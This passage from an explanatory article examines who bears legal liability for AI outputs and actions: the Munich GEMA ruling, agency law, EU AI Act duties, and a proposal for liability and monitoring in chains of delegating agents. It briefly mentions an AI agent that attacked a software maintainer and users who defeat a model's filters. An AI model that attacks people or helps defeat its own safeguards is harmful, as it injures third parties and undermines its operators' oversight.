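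The judges also considered what OpenAI should have foreseen. They called the company at least negligent, because researchers had shown in 2021 that its models memorised training data. One author of that study worked for OpenAI's parent company, which had confirmed the finding.

The court's reasoning about users depends on how simple the prompts were. It gives less protection to someone who pastes in the first verse and asks for the rest, or who spends hours trying to get around a filter. A court could reasonably hold such a user responsible, perhaps together with the company, for supplying some of the content or deliberately defeating a safeguard.

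The ruling against OpenAI isn't final. *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)*, a case summary, lists it as pending at the Higher Regional Court in Munich in a copy from September 2026. Another German judgment, which Gesetze Bayern (2026) published, went largely against the provider of a music generator. The company was liable even though the generator made each recording at a user's request.

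The U.S. Copyright Office and the Munich court agree that a short prompt determines little of the output's expression. The Office applies this to authorship and concludes that neither the person who typed the prompt nor anyone else is the author of that expression. The court applies it to liability and holds the company responsible rather than the person who typed the prompt.

### When one party answers for another

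Courts have long had rules for accidents and broken promises that involve someone acting on behalf of another person or company. Lawyers call the one who acts the agent and the other the principal. If a shop authorises an assistant to sell a bicycle for €200, the sale binds the shop. The sale can also bind the shop if it never gave the assistant this authority but led the buyer to believe it had.

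An employer also has to pay for harm that employees cause in the course of their work. If a delivery driver carelessly hits a cyclist during a delivery, the employer is liable even if it chose, trained and instructed the driver perfectly. It usually isn't liable if the driver was on a private trip. A business that hires an independent contractor is generally less exposed to liability, because it has less control over how the contractor works. Both employers and businesses that hire contractors can also be liable for their own carelessness, for example if they hired a driver they knew to be dangerous.

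These rules are hard to apply to software. The employer pays for a wrong that the driver committed, but an AI system is not a legal person and cannot commit a legal wrong, so there is no liability to pass to the employer. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential 2006 summary of American law, treats computer programs as instruments of the people who use them. A victim must therefore usually show that some person was careless, that a company broke a promise or that a product was defective.

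Treating software as an instrument works well in simple cases. Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a customer that he could apply for a bereavement discount after his flight. The airline argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. In 2024, a tribunal in British Columbia rejected this argument and ordered the airline to pay, because a company is responsible for the information on its website, whether it comes from a page or a chatbot.

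Negligence law works less well when an AI worker chooses an unexpected method and nobody was obviously careless. A legislature could close this gap by making companies liable for AI workers as they are for employees, but it would have to decide who the employer is. In the case of MJ Rathbun, the agent that attacked a software maintainer, the operator is the obvious candidate, but OpenClaw supplied the software and other companies supplied the models. Courts would also need a test for when an AI worker has acted outside its job, because it doesn't take the personal trips that help courts draw that line for human employees.

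### Providers and deployers under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act, which became law in 2024, assigns duties in advance according to a company's role. A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and supplies it under its own name. A deployer uses the system in its work. Most of their duties concern "high-risk" systems, such as those that select job applicants or assess people's creditworthiness. These duties do not apply yet.

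| | Provider | Deployer |
|---|---|---|
| Before use | Manage risks, test the system, write its documentation and instructions | Follow the instructions |
| Human oversight | Design the system so that people can oversee it | Appoint overseers with the necessary skill, training and authority |
| Data | Check the quality of the training and test data | Make sure that the input data it controls are relevant and representative |
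| During use | Correct faults, report serious incidents | Watch how the system performs, stop using it if it appears dangerous and inform the provider |
| Logs | Build in automatic logging | Keep the logs it controls for at least six months |

This division partly follows who controls what. The provider knows how it built the system, and the deployer knows what inputs the system receives and who is affected.

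A deployer takes on the provider's duties if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the intended purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk. The last condition matters most for prompts. Suppose a company writes standing instructions that tell a general-purpose chatbot to read applications and rank the candidates. The company has plausibly given the system a new, high-risk purpose, even without retraining the model. It would then have to do the risk management, testing and documentation that the Act requires of providers. The original provider would have to cooperate unless it had clearly ruled out such uses.

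These duties don't depend on each party's measured contribution to an outcome. A provider can break its duties even if the deployer's prompt caused a bad decision, and a deployer can break its duties by appointing an untrained overseer, even if nothing goes wrong.

The Act also leaves it mostly to national law, and to a separate EU directive on defective products, to decide how much a victim should receive and from whom. The directive counts software as a product, and member states have until 9 December 2026 to adopt it.

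### A restriction lost in a chain of agents

None of these rules was designed for chains in which one AI agent delegates work to another, which delegates to a third. The proposal by Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind is meant for such chains.

A shop's agent, A, has to advertise a sale by email, but only to customers who have agreed to receive advertising. A gives the job and the restriction to agent B, which another company runs. B writes the email and hires agent C, run by a third company, to send it. B mistakenly leaves out the restriction, and C emails all 10,000 customers, including 4,000 who never agreed.

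Tomašev and colleagues propose that responsibility follow the contracts. A has an agreement with B but none with C, so A holds B liable for everything B accepted, including the work B passed on to C. B cannot excuse itself by blaming C, but it can try to recover its loss from C under their agreement. That attempt would probably fail here, because C did exactly what B asked. The loss therefore stays with B's company, which seems right.

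If B had passed on the restriction and C had ignored it, the shop would see the same 4,000 unwanted emails, and only the message from B to C would distinguish the two cases. B would still have to compensate the shop, but could then recover the money from C's company.

The proposed monitoring might miss the mistake because A doesn't watch C directly. B checks C's work and sends A a signed report, along with C's signed confirmation. C can truthfully confirm that it followed its instructions, and B can truthfully report that C sent the emails. Both signatures would be valid even though the restriction had disappeared. Signatures prove who made a statement and that nobody altered it, but not that B gave C the right task.

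Other parts of the proposal would do more to prevent the error:

- Clear specification. Before delegating, A would define success in a form that somebody can check, for example that every recipient is on the list of customers who agreed. Tomašev and colleagues would split any task that is too vague to check into smaller ones. A check after sending would detect the mistake, while one before sending would prevent it.
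- Limited permissions. An agent could pass on only the access that a subtask requires. If A gave B only the 6,000 permitted addresses, B's forgetfulness would do no harm.
- A "liability firebreak". At certain points, an agent would have to accept full liability for everything that happens further down the chain, or stop and ask a person for renewed authority. The paper recommends stricter firebreaks for actions that nobody can undo, and gives sending an external email as an example.

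Limiting permissions is the most reliable of these because it doesn't require B to remember anything. But it works only for restrictions that software can enforce, such as withholding an address, so the shop can't use it to stop B from writing in a pushy tone.

The contracts also settle only who pays whom inside the chain. A customer who received an unwanted email has no contract with B or C, and would normally complain to the shop. B itself has no money, so "B is liable" has to mean that the company behind B is liable. If one company runs all three agents, there are no separate companies to hold liable, and the contracts are useful only for finding the fault.

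### Blame without control

Suppose the shop also has an employee approve every mailing. Her screen shows the text of the email and the number of recipients, but not whether they agreed to receive it. She approves dozens of mailings a day. She was the last person who could have stopped the 4,000 emails, so her manager blames her.

The human nearest to an automated system may take the blame for its failures despite having had little real control, which protects the system and its makers. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Tomašev and colleagues cite her work and warn against adding people to a delegation chain merely to absorb liability.

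One proposal is to make approval harder when a decision is risky or uncertain, for example by requiring the overseer to give a reason. But if the system interrupts people too often, they get used to approving everything. The extra effort also can't help an employee who lacks the relevant information. For example, writing a reason for each approval would not tell her which customers had agreed.

Other philosophers reply that the problem is how people assign blame, and that it does not justify giving up on human responsibility. Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven argued in 2018 that a system is under meaningful human control only if it responds to the relevant human reasons and its behaviour can be traced to at least one person who understands both what it can do and their own responsibility for it. That person may be a designer or manager rather than the operator.

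On this view, the employee deserves little blame. B's company could have tested whether its agent passes on restrictions, and the shop's manager could have put the missing information on the screen. How much blame each deserves depends on what they knew or should have known. If B had dropped restrictions twice before, its company would have little excuse. The Munich court reasoned similarly when it relied on the fact that OpenAI controlled training and knew that models memorise text.

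This is a good rule for deciding who deserves blame, but a weaker one for compensation. Sometimes the victim has bills to pay even though nobody could reasonably have foreseen the harm. A company may also prefer not to investigate its own agents if what it learns could make it liable. Judging the company by what it should have known reduces that problem, but is expensive to prove. The rule that makes employers pay for harm caused by their employees avoids both difficulties because it doesn't require the employer to be at fault. A legal system can use both rules, with the company compensating the victim and only people who had control facing punishment or dismissal.

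### Records that each approach needs

Saving only the final prompt is rarely enough. These are the main records that would help to settle each question:

| Question | Prompts and context | Permissions and other records |
|---|---|---|
| Who is the author? | Every prompt in order, and any drawing or text the person supplied | Intermediate outputs and later edits |
| Who infringed? | The exact prompts, including failed attempts and pasted text | Model version, training data, outputs from other simple prompts |
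| Must a principal pay? | Instructions, with the author of each part | The authority given to the worker, what outsiders were told about it, earlier warnings |
| Who has which duties under the AI Act? | Standing instructions that define the system's purpose | The provider's instructions for use, changes to the system, automatic logs |
| Who failed in a chain? | Every message between agents in full | The access each agent received and passed on, signed reports, contracts |
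| Who had control and foresight? | What the responsible person could see before deciding | Their power to stop the action, the time they had, earlier incidents |

In *Who is the 'I' in AI?*, Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues (2026) propose such a record for AI agents, a signed authorisation that links each agent to a responsible human and expires after a set time. This would make it harder for an owner to deny having authorised an agent, but the signature would be just as valid if the owner had no practical way to supervise the agent. Used alone, such a record could make Elish's problem worse, because it would always name a responsible person, whether or not that person had any control.

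*AESP* (Wang, 2026) describes software that records and enforces limits on what agents may spend. Before a payment, the software checks eight things, including the amount, the time, the recipient and the remaining budget. A payment that fails a check goes to the owner for approval, and raising a spending limit requires biometric confirmation, such as a fingerprint. When two agents make a deal, both sign the terms.

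These checks would enforce some restrictions that an agent has forgotten. If an owner allows payments only to approved suppliers and the agent forgets this, the software still stops payments to anyone else, provided that the agent cannot bypass the checks. Wang hypothesises that the system will block at least 90% of unauthorised payments while blocking or referring at most 5% of legitimate ones, and sets out a plan to test this. At 1,000 legitimate payments a day, 5% could mean up to 50 requests for approval, enough to create a real risk that the reviewer will approve payments carelessly.

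Complete records can also conflict with privacy and trade secrets. B's company may not want the shop to know which supplier it uses, and the messages may contain customers' details. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that a trusted service could confirm progress without revealing the raw logs. That may be enough for routine checks. But in a dispute over the lost restriction, an independent person would still have to read B's original message to C, so B's company would have to keep it.
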